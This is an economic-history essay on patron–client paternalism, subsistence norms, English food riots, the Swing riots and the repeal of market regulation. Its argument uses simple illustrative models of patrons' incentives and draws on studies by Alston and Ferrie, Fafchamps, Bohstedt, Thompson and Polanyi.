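Maya workers on estates in Yucatán, Mexico, which grew henequen for its fibre, ran up large debts to the owner when they married. Alston, Mattiace and Nonnenmacher (2009), in *Coercion, Culture, and Contracts*, found that workers never repaid most of this money and that the more productive workers owed more. This fits payment for labour better than kindness, which would have given an owner no particular reason to favour his best workers. But debt also ties workers to an estate, so the finding fits coercion equally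 well.

### Why patrons opposed public welfare

A tenant who can get a government pension has less to fear from losing the planter's favour. Alston and Ferrie used this to explain why southern members of Congress resisted parts of the early American welfare state. The Social Security Act of 1935 left farm workers out of both old-age insurance and unemployment insurance. Old-age pensions threatened planters less because the states could keep the payments low. State aid to mothers was also lower in the South, averaging $19.68 per recipient in 1934 in the southern states that paid it, against $25.82 elsewhere.

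Southern politicians welcomed the Agricultural Adjustment Administration, a farm programme that local landowners largely ran and from which the biggest planters gained most, but they objected to programmes that would have helped tenants without going through the planter. In *The Politics of Maintaining Paternalism*, Alston and Ferrie (1999) argue that planters also tried to keep out merchants who sold on better terms, outside investors, and news of jobs in the North, because a worker with other choices would ask for more. De Oliveira, in *Turnover or Cash*, found that sharecropping declined in counties that gained a new post office between 1880 and 1940. Because post offices carried news of industrial jobs, this suggests that many sharecroppers had accepted their contracts for lack of anything better.

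The evidence about motives in Congress is indirect. Congress recorded no votes on whether to cover farm workers, and the Treasury had argued that contributions from them would be hard to collect. Alston and Ferrie reply that stamp books could have solved much of this problem, as they did in Britain, which brought farm labourers into its scheme in 1936. Racism alone does not explain the exclusion, since it affected more white workers than black ones.

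The rival explanation, that planters wanted cheap labour, is harder to dismiss. The historian J. Morgan Kousser, reviewing their book for the Independent Institute, objected that nobody knows how common or how generous paternalism was. If only a few planters gave these benefits, or gave them to only a few workers, the wish to keep wages low would be enough to explain the planters' politics. He pointed out that farm companies in California, which employed migrant workers and gave them no such benefits, also fought government interference. Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* raises another doubt. It reports that an extremely high number of tenants had been on their farms for less than a year, and benefits could not have secured long service from people who left after one harvest. Perhaps the benefits went to a core of trusted families while others came and went. The theory would then be right about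 those families, who also had the most to lose when the planter stopped needing them.

### A model of the patron's promise

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much help a self-interested patron would give. Each season a client does loyal work worth *B* to the patron, who then gives him help costing *t*. If the patron ever withholds the help, the client withdraws his labour for good. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is what a pound next season is worth to the patron today. It is lower if he is impatient or thinks the arrangement may soon end for some other reason.

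A patron who always gives the help gains *B* − *t* every season. Counting later seasons at their value today, he has

(*B* − *t*) + *d*(*B* − *t*) + *d*²(*B* − *t*) + … = (*B* − *t*) / (1 − *d*).

If he withholds the help this season, he keeps the whole of *B* once and gets nothing afterwards. He therefore goes on giving as long as

(*B* − *t*) / (1 − *d*) ≥ *B*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives *B* − *t* ≥ *B* − *dB*, and so

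*t* ≤ *dB*.

With *d* = 0.9 and labour worth 100 a season, the patron will give up to 90. If the value of the labour falls to 10, he will give no more than 9, though the client's family needs as much food as before. If it takes 30 to get them through the winter, the patron has reason to keep his promise before the fall but not after it.

The patron will give at most *dB*, and he may give much less. If the client could live equally well elsewhere on 40, the patron has to offer him at least that, and anything from 40 to 90 would keep both of them in the arrangement. Patrons who keep traders and recruiters away are trying to lower the client's minimum, and a public pension raises it. The model does not determine where between the two limits they will settle. Custom may decide it, so the beliefs about fairness that Scott describes could matter even in a bargain between selfish people.

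Past service does not appear in the formula. A labourer who has worked for forty years and can do no more has a *B* of zero, so the formula implies that the patron will give him nothing. Yet planters did help loyal tenants in old age. Self-interest can explain this if younger workers see how the old are treated. Suppose a planter gains 40 a season from each of twenty families, after paying for their benefits. He will spend 60 a season on a retired couple if turning them out would lose him the families' trust. If he needs only one family, he would be spending 60 to protect a gain of 40, so the old couple's security depends on how many young people he wants to employ.

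### Reciprocity without a court

Economists have published fuller models of promises that no court enforces. *Reciprocity without Commitment* (Coate and Ravallion 1993) models two self-interested households whose incomes rise and fall independently, and identifies the best sharing arrangement that both would keep voluntarily. In a given year, the household with the better harvest is in the patron's position, because it gives something now that it could keep. In return, it gets help from the other household when its own harvest is bad.

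A rich landlord seldom needs a poor man's grain, so the prospect of receiving grain in return gives him little reason to help. Fafchamps argues that the poor must therefore compensate him with small gifts, news of good bargains, and labour whenever he asks for it. On this account, the patron could do without the arrangement but stays in it because he profits. The poor may see that he is exploiting them and still accept it, because his stores are their only protection against a disaster that strikes the whole village.

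Fafchamps also offers a reason why such arrangements guarantee subsistence instead of sharing everything equally. If twenty households pooled their whole harvest, each would keep only a twentieth of any extra grain it grew, and people would work less. Under a guarantee against starvation, people keep most of the reward for their work. Scott's subsistence norm may therefore have been a practical rule as well as a moral one.

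On poverty, Fafchamps seems to contradict Popkin. Popkin thought that people close to subsistence would be slow to contribute, while Fafchamps argues that the fear of facing hunger alone makes them keep their promises. Both can be right, depending on the kind of misfortune. If one family's crop fails this year and another's next year, each has good reason to help. When a drought ruins everyone, or one family becomes permanently poorer, those who help can expect little in return.

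Fafchamps uses this to explain why help can fail in a famine. Repeated droughts force poor families to sell their animals and tools, and hunger makes them too weak to work. They have less to offer in future, so better-off people stop helping them. Others may follow an influential patron's lead, so being dropped by him "may be a death warrant". In the simple model, *B* has fallen because the client is starving, and the patron's help ends when the client needs it most.

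This view is hard to reconcile with what English magistrates did. The dearth orders made farmers sell grain to the poor in small lots in the years when a calculating patron would have stopped helping people. Many of the buyers were weavers, miners or other tradesmen who had never worked for those farmers. The view better explains why a farmer looked after his own men, and it may explain part of the poor relief in corn counties, where farmers who paid the rates needed plenty of labourers at harvest.

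The simple model also exaggerates the client's power by assuming that he will never again work for a patron who has cheated him. A hungry man may go back as soon as the patron offers to start again, and a patron who expects this can withhold help and reconcile afterwards. Fafchamps suggests that groups of equals solve the problem with fines, because the injured party gains by collecting them. But a tenant can seldom fine his landlord, so the patron may stop giving well before *t* reaches *dB*, unless something other than the fear of losing labour makes him keep his promise.

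### Affection, faith and reputation

Alston and Ferrie suspect that some planters and workers grew close, and that this further reduced the need for supervision, but their theory does not depend on it. The sale of an estate would be a good test of whether affection mattered. The new owner needs as much labour as the old one did but has no personal ties to the tenants. If he keeps helping working families but evicts the retired ones, and the workers stay, the pensions probably depended on the old owner's affection, since a purely calculating owner would already have stopped paying them.

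If landlords are only buying labour, two who grow the same crop and need the same number of workers should treat people much alike, whether or not they are devout. If the devout one also feeds strangers and disabled people who will never work for him, and does so when nobody is looking, his faith affects whom he helps in a way that payment for labour does not explain.

Reputation is harder to separate from the exchange, because a good name among workers helps a patron to hire. Fafchamps describes patrons who compete for clients with lavish spending and generous help, which brings them prestige. But a landowner may also want his neighbours and equals to think well of him. If that is his motive, he will give more in public than in private, and he will keep giving after he stops hiring, for as long as they still expect it.

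Planters also enjoyed deference for its own sake, which the model can add to *B*. If a client's labour is worth 10 and his deference is worth 40, the patron will give up to 45, so some help would continue even if the work disappeared. It would go to people who showed respect. Such a patron would cut off a tenant who voted against him or spoke to him as an equal, however well the man worked.

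## The view that concessions were won by riot

In bad years many English farmers and gentlemen helped people who had never worked for them. The historian John Bohstedt (2010) argues in *The Politics of Provisions* that magistrates and gentlemen found food for the poor because riots threatened their authority, and because ruling by soldiers alone was expensive and made them hated.

Bohstedt counts more than 700 food riots in England and Wales between 1550 and 1820. They came in waves, because the harvest failed once or twice in most decades, and became much more common in the eighteenth century. Probably two in three took place in or started from towns of at least 2,500 people, although fewer than a third of the English lived in such towns even in 1801.

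### Bargaining by riot

Rioters seized wheat, flour and potatoes, and sometimes took over a whole market. In a price-setting riot they sold the food at a price they thought fair and often gave the owner the money. They knew they could be hanged for it. "We'd rather be hanged than starved" became their slogan, and after the riots of 1766 eight people were hanged and 28 were transported to the American colonies.

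A magistrate facing a rioting crowd had few soldiers at hand, and some of them had mixed feelings about the job. If they opened fire, he still had to govern the town afterwards. He could instead urge farmers to bring out their corn, and the gentlemen of the town could subscribe money to buy grain and sell it cheaply. The authorities often used troops to clear the streets, provided relief to keep the crowd from returning, and then put a few ringleaders on trial. The crowd also had reason to settle, since people could go home once they had bread, and every further day of rioting was dangerous.

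Bohstedt describes the riots as "bargaining by riot" and concludes that they worked, because they increasingly led wealthy citizens to bring in supplies. He calls them a kind of first draft of the welfare state. His conclusion is a judgement of how things usually went, and a count of riots cannot settle it, because gentlemen also raised money in towns where nobody had rioted. They may have done so from fear of a riot or from a sense of duty.

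Some people in authority said openly that they wanted to prevent disorder. In 1800 Lord Kenyon, the chief justice, explained why he insisted that forestalling was still an offence. When people knew they had a law to turn to, he said, "it composed their minds", and this removed the danger of insurrection. In a later article, Bohstedt quotes the chief medical officer of the Board of Education making a similar argument in 1914, that food riots came largely from the hunger of children and that feeding them would remove much of the cause. Parliament had allowed free school meals for poor children in 1906.

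### Necessity and old law

Thompson thought that crowds took confidence from the old market laws and often believed they were enforcing them. Bohstedt thinks they acted mainly from necessity. Rioters did not have to know any Tudor statute to believe that a person about to starve may take what he needs, whatever the law of property says. By the middle of the eighteenth century most grain probably changed hands outside the market-place, so many riots happened on roads, at mills and in farmyards, where the old market rules were of little use. *Mob rule with an eye for morals* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of essays on the subject, reports Bohstedt's view that the rioters of 1740 were inventing traditions rather than appealing to old ones.

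Hunger does not explain everything the crowds did. Hungry people who cared only about eating would have kept the flour and the money. Instead, crowds sold the flour at a set price and paid the owner, which suggests they thought he had a right to some payment, but not to whatever he could get. Paying him was also prudent, because a jury might see a man who had paid for his corn as less of a thief, and a magistrate could more easily make terms with people who wanted a cheaper loaf than with people who wanted everything. Even if hunger sent the crowds out, their ideas about fairness made it possible for magistrates to bargain with them.

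### What Williams and Stevenson objected to

Other critics doubted that beliefs about fairness explained much. Dale Williams, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the riots of 1766, complained in 1976 that Thompson was replacing economic causes with custom. Thompson replied that of course the rioters were hungry, and some were close to starving, but that hunger alone does not explain what they did about it. Hungry people have also begged, prayed, petitioned, stolen food and left their villages. Riot was something people had learned to do together, and how they did it depended on their customs.

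In 1984 Williams attacked Thompson again, arguing that the rioters of 1766 all took part in the most developed capitalist market in the world and that Thompson had paid too little attention to how such a system creates wealth. Thompson replied with evidence from Williams's own thesis, which describes clothworkers in the west of England who stopped grain from leaving the district, kept order in the markets they controlled and forced farmers to send in supplies. They also destroyed the sifting machinery of millers they wanted to punish. For a time the sheriff of Gloucestershire could do little but meet their demands, and their actions prompted local charity. Thompson thought the clothworkers might have prevented a famine.

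Williams was right that the rioters depended on the market, but a weaver who sold his cloth and bought his bread could still think that a miller had cheated him. The rioters' success in 1766 does not show whether the sheriff agreed with them or only feared them. He may have done both, since he wrote that the mobs had committed acts of "wantonness and excess", but also others of courage, prudence and justice.

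John Stevenson complained that Thompson told readers "virtually nothing" about why some places had repeated riots while others had almost none. Thompson replied that he had written about the beliefs of the crowd, and that studies of prices and studies of beliefs could complement each other. This is a fair defence of his essay, but if working people in many places shared the same beliefs about bread, those beliefs cannot explain why some towns rioted in every bad year and others stayed quiet.

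### Who could riot

*Food Riots and the Politics of Provisions in World History* (Bohstedt 2014) argues that rioters needed leverage, meaning something they could withhold or inflict, and enough trust in each other to use it. If hunger and outrage were enough, Bohstedt remarks, "world history would consist mostly of food riots". People had to expect their neighbours to stand with them and the authorities to give way rather than shoot. They judged the authorities by their ordinary dealings with them and by what had happened in the last dearth.

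He had already compared Devon and Manchester in an earlier book, *Riots and Community Politics in England and Wales*, which has a chapter called *Devon's Classic Food Riots* and another describing Manchester as "a Town of Strangers". In the small towns of Devon, rioters knew each other and the men they were bargaining with. Manchester had grown fast and had fewer such ties, which made it harder for crowds to negotiate and for magistrates to trust them to go home.

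Bohstedt thinks that the demands of the poor carried most weight in wartime, because the government needed their service and loyalty. On this view, the poor of the 1790s won concessions partly because Britain was at war with France, and peace would weaken their position even if bread cost just as much.

The food riots of 2007–08 fit this account. Bohstedt cites a finding that only six of the 32 countries the World Bank classed as fragile had riots. Burundi, Niger and Sierra Leone, among the hungriest countries in the world, had none. These countries may have stayed quiet because people lacked organisation, feared the police or, in many cases, grew their own food, but the count doesn't show which.

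### Famine without riot

Thompson himself pointed out that people often starved without rioting. They have to riot early, while they still have the strength, and they need a target, such as grain in a barn or on a barge whose owner they can force to sell. In the sheep and cattle country of north-west England, people seem to have died of hunger as late as the 1590s and 1620s. Thompson quotes the historian Buchanan Sharp's remark that the poor there "starved to death quietly, & created no problems of order for their governors". The classic study of famine in Cumberland and Westmorland reports no disturbances.

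Ireland was Thompson's other main example. He mentions a few riots against food exports early in the famine of 1845–47, then quotes the Queen's speech of 1847, which praised the Irish people for their "patience and resignation", and repeats accounts of families in the west who walled themselves up in their cabins to die. Later research has corrected part of this. According to RTÉ's *'Hunger will break through a wall'*, the late 1840s were the most intense period of food protest in Irish history. Many Irish people rioted, and a great many still starved. They had food to seize, but the government that could have stopped the exports was in London, and it had less to fear from a crowd in Galway than an Exeter magistrate had from a crowd in his own street.

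The Bengal famine of 1866 killed many rural households that, according to Thompson's source, never uttered a complaint. But India also had serious food riots in the nineteenth century, and the historian David Arnold found that officials could not keep to their policy of leaving the grain market alone when riot and famine threatened. He and Bohstedt would expect the quietest famines to be among the deadliest, because nobody was putting pressure on the government.

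During the Bengal famine of 1873–74, more than 400,000 people settled along the roads where the government was giving out relief and work. They sat in silence and did not riot, yet the government brought in rice from Burma and few of them died. Officials could save lives without the threat of a riot if they were willing to spend the money.

North-west England shows what could happen when officials did less. The dearth orders of the 1590s and 1620s told justices in Westmorland, as in Kent, to see that the poor could buy grain, but people in Westmorland died anyway. The district grew little corn, so the justices had few full barns to search, and the deaths are therefore not quite a test of a norm without force behind it. Somebody would have had to buy grain elsewhere and carry it over bad roads. The orders did not say who should pay for this, and the hungry could not make anyone do so.

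Rulers could gain from being seen to help the poor, so force was not their only reason to act. Thompson cites John Walter and Keith Wrightson, who found that seventeenth-century authorities could strengthen their position in a dearth by enforcing the market laws and proclaiming public fasts. Some of this helped the poor, but a ruler could also get credit for caring by proclaiming a fast, which cost less than buying grain. The subsistence norm gave hungry people a claim to food, but whether they got any often depended on what they could do if the claim was refused.

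### Adding a threat to the patron's promise

We can add fear of riot to the earlier model, in which a patron gives help costing *t* as long as *t* ≤ *dB*, where *B* is the value of the client's labour and *d* is the discount factor. Suppose a patron who withholds help also expects to lose *R* in every later season, because people may burn his ricks or break his machines.

If he always helps, he still has (*B* − *t*) / (1 − *d*). If he withholds the help, he keeps *B* once and then loses *R* each season from the next one onwards:

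*B* − *dR* − *d*²*R* − … = *B* − *dR* / (1 − *d*).

He goes on helping as long as

(*B* − *t*) / (1 − *d*) ≥ *B* − *dR* / (1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives *B* − *t* ≥ *B* − *dB* − *dR*, and so

*t* ≤ *d*(*B* + *R*).

Suppose a machine now does all the client's work, so *B* is zero. His family needs help worth 30 a season, and *d* is 0.9. Without a threat, the patron gives nothing. If there is a one in ten chance each season that a hungry neighbourhood will burn property worth 400, *R* is 0.1 × 400 = 40. The patron will then give as much as 0.9 × 40 = 36, so the family gets its 30 even though nobody needs its labour.

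The patron may have a cheaper way to protect himself. Suppose he can hire watchmen for 10 a season, reducing the chance of a fire to one in fifty. His expected loss from fire is then 8, so withholding help costs him 18 a season. The limit drops to 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, and he will hire the watchmen and stop helping the family. Relief given out of fear therefore becomes less secure as policing improves.

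The threat of riot gives a landowner a reason to help the poor only if helping reduces the threat. If people would burn his ricks anyway, he saves nothing by feeding them. Custom helped here, because a crowd that always stopped when bread came down to the old price gave gentlemen a reason to lower it. The model also leaves out the landowner's neighbours. His generosity cannot calm a whole district if they give nothing, so each landowner would like the others to pay. Town subscriptions and the poor rate eased this problem by sharing the cost.

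### The Swing riots

In 1830 English farm labourers rioted because threshing machines were taking their winter work. They had earned up to half their winter income by threshing, beating grain out of the ear with a flail. A worker could thresh about five times as much with a horse-driven machine as by hand, and about ten times as much with a water-driven one. The riots began in Kent in August and spread to 45 counties, with about 3,000 incidents in all. Labourers burned barns and haystacks, demanded money and food, and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the Crown commuted.

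Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They used advertisements in sixty regional newspapers and agricultural surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had the machines. About 13.6 per cent of the parishes with no recorded machine had a riot, against 26.1 per cent of those with one.

Comparing parishes with and without machines could mislead, because farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, and parishes with machines might have been more restless for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, but they had not been calmer in earlier decades. This makes it likely that the machines caused much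 of the unrest.

The estimated effect, more than six extra riots for each machine, is too large to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. Most machines never appeared in the newspapers or surveys. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertised one, so each machine in the data probably represents several others nearby.

The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land and labourers could no longer keep a cow there. These results rest on simpler comparisons, but they suggest that people fought hardest for their threshing work where they had little else to live on.

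### What the labourers won

The agricultural historian E. J. T. Collins writes that many farmers put their machines aside after the 1830 riots to placate the labourers, and that some landlords ordered them to. In his view, the memory of the riots still influenced employers in the 1860s. Many threshed only their wheat by machine and kept the flail for other grain, because they did not want to put too many men out of work at once. Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), the working paper behind their article, reports that farmers in the riot areas adopted new machinery more slowly for decades, and that people there took out fewer patents. The published article does not repeat this claim, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

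Farmers also had other reasons to keep the flail. Before the riots, some parishes paid farmers who used hand labour, since the ratepayers would otherwise have had to support the men. One Northamptonshire farmer, whose parish had always been short of work for labourers, said he used the machine only when his men preferred to do something else. Collins connects the faster spread of machines after 1835 with a growing demand for farm labour, and from 1850 with the movement of labourers out of the countryside. Farmers could then use machines without leaving so many people out of work. Fear need not explain all of their restraint, but many farmers put working machines away immediately after the riots, which the labourers' poverty alone had not led them to do.

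The riots also affected Parliament. At most three per cent of the English could vote in 1830, and many voters were tenant farmers or small-town tradesmen who lived near the riots. The Whig party, which took office that November, wanted a limited reform of Parliament, and most Tories opposed it. The general election of 1831 was in effect a referendum on the Whigs' bill.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Between the elections of 1830 and 1831, the average share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. They compared constituencies that had been equally friendly to the Whigs before and found that nearby riots could account for about half of this rise. They also estimated the effect using each constituency's travelling time from Sevenoaks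 in Kent, where the riots began, because the unrest had spread along the roads. These estimates were larger, enough to explain the whole rise. The riots did not predict how the same places had voted in 1830, which makes it less likely that labourers rioted where reform was already popular.

The riots were only one reason for reform. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, studied the Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the Reform Bill survived by 302 to 301. In explaining the result, they gave more weight to peaceful agitation and mass support than to rural violence. The bill also had to pass the House of Lords, and unrest in the towns helped push it through in May 1832.

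### Why the powerful might give away votes

The voters of 1831 could have promised the poor more relief instead of changing who elected Parliament. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have explained why a ruling class might share power instead. Poor people can seldom organise a serious threat. When they do, the rulers will promise almost anything, but everyone knows they can break the promise once the crowds have gone home, so the poor may refuse to settle for relief. A vote is harder to take back, and it gives people some control over policy in quiet years.

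Suppose, for example, that the poor can threaten a revolution in one season out of ten, and that the rulers pay relief of 30 only in those seasons. In a season when the poor can make the threat, they get 30 and can expect an average of 3 in each later season. With *d* at 0.9, the relief is worth 30 + 27 = 57 to them. If a revolution would bring them 10 every season, it is worth 100, so they will revolt. Rulers who cannot credibly promise steady relief could offer votes instead. If voters could secure themselves 12 every season, the vote is worth 120, and the poor will accept it. The rulers would prefer this if a revolution would cost them more. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution also led to such reforms in other countries of nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

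The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to householders in the towns with property worth at least ten pounds a year, and to tenants in the counties who paid fifty pounds in rent. It raised the electorate from two or three per cent of the population to between four and six. The farm labourers who had rioted gained nothing from it directly. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have hoped a limited reform would separate the radical leaders from the poor, who would be less dangerous without them. The riots helped to win a lasting concession for middle-class people who might otherwise have led the labourers. The labourers' own gains depended on farmers who remembered the burning ricks and on ratepayers who did not want to support more men out of work.

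## What ended the regulation of food markets

By the time the labourers rioted in 1830, Parliament had removed much of the law that once protected them as buyers of bread. It abolished the rules piecemeal between 1772 and 1844, while some judges and magistrates tried to keep them.

### A repeal that left the offence standing

Parliament argued over the market laws from 1767, after a wave of food riots, and repealed the statutes against forestalling in 1772, four years before Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*. Thompson notes that the repealing Act was badly drafted. It removed the statutes but left the judge-made common law in place. The 1780 edition of Richard Burn's handbook for magistrates warned that it was still an offence to buy too early, to regrate, or to spread false rumours to raise a price.

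Lord Kenyon was saying nothing new when he told a Shropshire grand jury in 1795 that forestalling was still a crime. He declined to say whether Parliament had been wise to repeal the statutes against it. Prosecutions had never been common, but there were probably more in 1795 and 1800–01 than at any time in the previous twenty-five years. Private associations formed in several counties to prosecute offenders.

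### Rusby and Waddington

The two best-known cases came in July 1800. On 4 July a dealer named John Rusby stood trial at the Guildhall in London for reselling oats at the Corn Exchange on the same day he bought them there. He had bought ninety quarters at 41 shillings and resold thirty at 44, a gain of £4 10s. Kenyon, who presided, deplored the situation of the poor and said he wished that Adam Smith had lived to hear the evidence. The special jury convicted Rusby, though its members were merchants, who might have been expected to sympathise with a dealer. The public was eager to read about the trial. A London printer published an eight-page pamphlet, *The trial of J. Rushby*, and a Newcastle printer sold another, *Regrating and forestalling*, through his newsmen in town and country. That September a crowd attacked Rusby's house.

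Rusby escaped punishment because the judges later divided equally on whether regrating was an offence at common law. The legal digest *Rex v Lord Rusby* quotes Kenyon as saying that the common law was as old as civilised society and had grown "with the wisdom of mankind". This flexible idea of the law allowed a judge to punish a dealer after Parliament had repealed the statutes, but it also allowed another judge to decide that the common law no longer condemned such dealing.

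Samuel Ferrand Waddington, a hop merchant, stood trial at Worcester on 29 July for engrossing hops and other offences in the hop trade, and the Court of King's Bench upheld his conviction. According to the law report quoted in the blog post *Another Georgian Ruling On The English Law Of Hops*, most of the evidence concerned "forehand bargains", in which he bought planters' crops while they were still growing. Smith had defended corn merchants who contracted with farmers in advance. Waddington was also a well-known radical, which may have made him an easier target.

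The two cases concerned oats, which Londoners bought mainly for their horses, and hops, which brewers used to flavour beer, so neither was directly about bread. Kenyon was defending a principle, and although his anger matched that of the crowds who wanted cheaper wheat, they gained little else from either verdict.

### The Duke of Portland's letters

During the scarcity of 1800–01, while Kenyon was denouncing dealers, the Duke of Portland protected them as Home Secretary. He wrote to local authorities around the country telling them to leave prices alone.

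In September 1800 some people in Oxford brought hampers of butter into the market, sold it at a shilling a pound and gave the money to the owner. Cavalry arrived at the request of the University's vice-chancellor. The town clerk wrote to Portland that the mayor and magistrates were surprised by the soldiers. He said that nobody had shown any disposition to riot, except possibly in the sale of the butter, and that the magistrates were suppressing forestallers, whom they blamed for the high prices. Portland replied that the sale was "a violent and unjustifiable attack on property" and that the magistrates should have arrested those responsible. In a private letter he called the corporation foolish.

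Portland also objected to help for the poor when no crowd was involved. In April 1801 he learned from Earl Mount Edgcumbe that farmers in Cornwall had agreed to supply the markets at reduced prices. The earl described the agreement as voluntary, but Portland had heard that the county authorities had put pressure on the farmers. He answered that any such scheme would make the distress worse by deterring investment in farming. He also discouraged generous subscriptions for cheap corn, because he thought they used up the stock. In March 1801 he sent a circular to the lords lieutenant, the Crown's chief representatives in the counties, criticising local authorities who had revived the old laws against sale by sample. He told the vice-chancellor that the people the law called engrossers were really "purveyors and provident Stewards of the Public".

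Firmness was also cheaper for Portland than for the magistrates, who had to live among the people who bought the butter.

### Wages, bread and the end of the offences

Parliament turned next to the rules on labour. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 had allowed justices to fix wages and required seven years' apprenticeship in many trades. Few justices still fixed wages by 1800, but handloom weavers whose pay was falling wanted them to start again. Parliament repealed the wage clauses in 1813 and the apprenticeship clauses in 1814. By the usual account, petitions to keep the apprenticeship rules had about 300,000 signatures and petitions for repeal had about 2,000.

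In 1815 Parliament ended the Assize of Bread in London. Two later Bread Acts, in 1822 for London and in 1836 for the rest of the country, let bakers set their own prices but required them to sell most bread by weight and allowed magistrates to punish them for adulterating it. In 1844 Parliament abolished the common-law offences of forestalling, regrating and engrossing, which by then had little practical importance.

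After all this, a family that could not afford bread had only charity and parish relief to turn to.

### Why the rules went

The loss of mutual dependence cannot explain this sequence, because the rich needed the labour of the poor throughout. During the wars with France, from 1793 to 1815, the army and navy were taking men while landowners were enclosing about three million acres, or 9 per cent of England. Much of that land became arable and needed workers. After 1815 many southern parishes had more labourers than work, but the government had already settled its policy on food prices, and the mills and mines were hiring more people than ever.

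Ministers' conversion to Smith's ideas explains much of why regulation ended. Pitt and Lord Grenville, who became his foreign secretary, read Smith's digression on the corn trade together in the 1780s and, in Thompson's words, "became wholly converted". When Pitt wavered in the scarcity of 1800, Grenville persuaded him to return to Smith's view. Portland's objection to the Cornish agreement is hard to explain unless he held similar beliefs, since the farmers had accepted the lower price.

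A case from India supports the same conclusion. During a scarcity in western India in 1812, the judge and magistrate of Kaira asked the government to import grain and sell it to retailers at little more than it cost. Although English farmers had nothing to gain from the price of grain in Gujarat, the governor in council refused, citing Smith's digression as "irresistibly applicable" wherever there were grain merchants.

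But ministers did not follow Smith in opposing restrictions on imports. In 1815, the year it freed London's bakers, Parliament also kept foreign wheat off the home market until the price reached 80 shillings a quarter. Supporters of this Corn Law said that it would keep English land planted with corn and make the country safer, and some no doubt believed it. Still, a Parliament of landowners had accepted free trade where it let their tenants sell at the best price and rejected it where it would have lowered the price. Parliament did not repeal the Corn Laws until 1846.

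Landowners and farmers had a great deal at stake. The agricultural writer Arthur Young calculated that in 1795–96 the wheat crop was less than 25 per cent short, while the price rose by 81 per cent. Farmers who sold three-quarters of their usual quantity at that price would have taken about 36 per cent more money than in a normal year. Young put the gain to agriculture at £20 million. According to an estimate that Thompson takes from the historian G. E. Mingay, rents rose by 40 to 50 per cent between 1750 and 1790, and by another 80 to 90 per cent by 1815, which would put them at more than two and a half times their 1750 level.

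Farmers had always liked high prices, though, so their interest alone does not explain why the rules ended when they did. The change was that farmers could now wait for a high price and choose where to sell. Country banks lent them money to pay the rent, so even small farmers could hold back corn until the spring. Better-connected markets let them sell to distant customers. Davies, who collected household budgets, wrote in 1795 that it was "out of the course of business" for a farmer to sell corn by the bushel to a poor man, except in a few places as a favour to his own labourers. An obligation to everyone who came to market had shrunk to one that farmers owed their own workers, which is roughly what the theory of payment for labour would predict.

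Magistrates could not enforce the old market rules against men who supplied the navy or London without stopping those supplies, which the government would not have allowed. At Chudleigh in Devon, in 1795, a miller stopped supplying local people with flour because he had a contract to supply the navy with ship's biscuit. A crowd destroyed his machinery, and he told the authorities that his contract had given rise to "an Idea" that he had done the community much injury. Near Tiverton, people threatened to pull down or burn the house of a farmer and publican who collected his neighbours' butter for the London waggon.

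The growth of a national market made the old rules harder to enforce, but it did not force anyone to abolish what was left of them, or Portland to lecture the mayor of Oxford. A town could keep its Assize of Bread while its wheat came from fifty miles away, as London did until 1815.

Thompson emphasizes that during the wars, fear of the French Revolution made the gentry see sedition in any crowd that set a price, and fear of invasion led the government to raise the Volunteers, part-time soldiers whom magistrates could call out quickly. A magistrate with armed men nearby had less need to bargain, which helps to explain why a harder policy was possible in 1800. But the Volunteers cannot explain the repeal of 1772, which came before they were raised. Soldiers were also not wholly dependable. In 1795 the authorities executed several militiamen for helping to set prices in Sussex, and at Lewes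 somebody put up a notice calling on soldiers to take revenge.

Argument was the main cause of the repeal of 1772, while conviction and armed force together explain the refusal to restore controls in 1800–01. Landowners' interests better explain why Parliament never restored them later, and why it favoured free trade at home but not with other countries. The government still cared whether people ate. It encouraged large grain imports during the wartime scarcities, and generally sold its own cargoes at the port where they landed to avoid undercutting inland dealers. Ministers accepted that they should help to get grain into the country, but would not help anyone to buy it below the market price.

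### Polanyi's double movement

The Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi made these changes part of a larger argument in *The Great Transformation* (1944). People had always bought and sold things, he thought, but custom, religion and government had limited how they did so. Nineteenth-century reformers tried to let prices govern the whole economy, which required labour, land and money to be for sale like everything else.

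Polanyi called labour, land and money "fictitious commodities" because nobody produces them to sell. Labour is people's activity, land is nature, and money is a token of purchasing power. When the price of hats falls, a hatter can make fewer and store the unsold ones, but a labourer whose wage falls below the cost of his food cannot wait for wages to recover. Polanyi argued that treating people and land as commodities would destroy them, so attempts to free the market provoked measures to protect society from it, including factory laws, trade unions and tariffs. He called this the double movement. He also claimed that governments had planned the free market, while the protective measures arose without a plan.

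Portland's letters support Polanyi's claim that laissez-faire was planned. The authorities in Oxford and Cornwall would have kept pressing sellers to lower prices if a determined minister had not intervened to free the market.

The protective side of the theory fits the evidence less well. Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802, eleven years before it repealed the wage clauses. The Act dealt with pauper children whom parishes had apprenticed to cotton mills, and its supporters worried more about the children's morals than about their long hours. It extended the old apprenticeship laws, so it can hardly have been a reaction to their repeal. The Factory Acts of 1833 and 1847, which limited working hours and created inspectors, fit the theory better.

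Historians have also objected to Polanyi's dates. He believed that the allowances agreed at Speenhamland in 1795 had prevented a real labour market until the Poor Law reform of 1834. But the Speenhamland scale was never a national system, and large numbers of English people had worked for wages for centuries. The Statute of Artificers was already regulating wages in 1563. Thompson quotes the economist Daniel Thorner's warning that peasants had long produced both for themselves and for sale.

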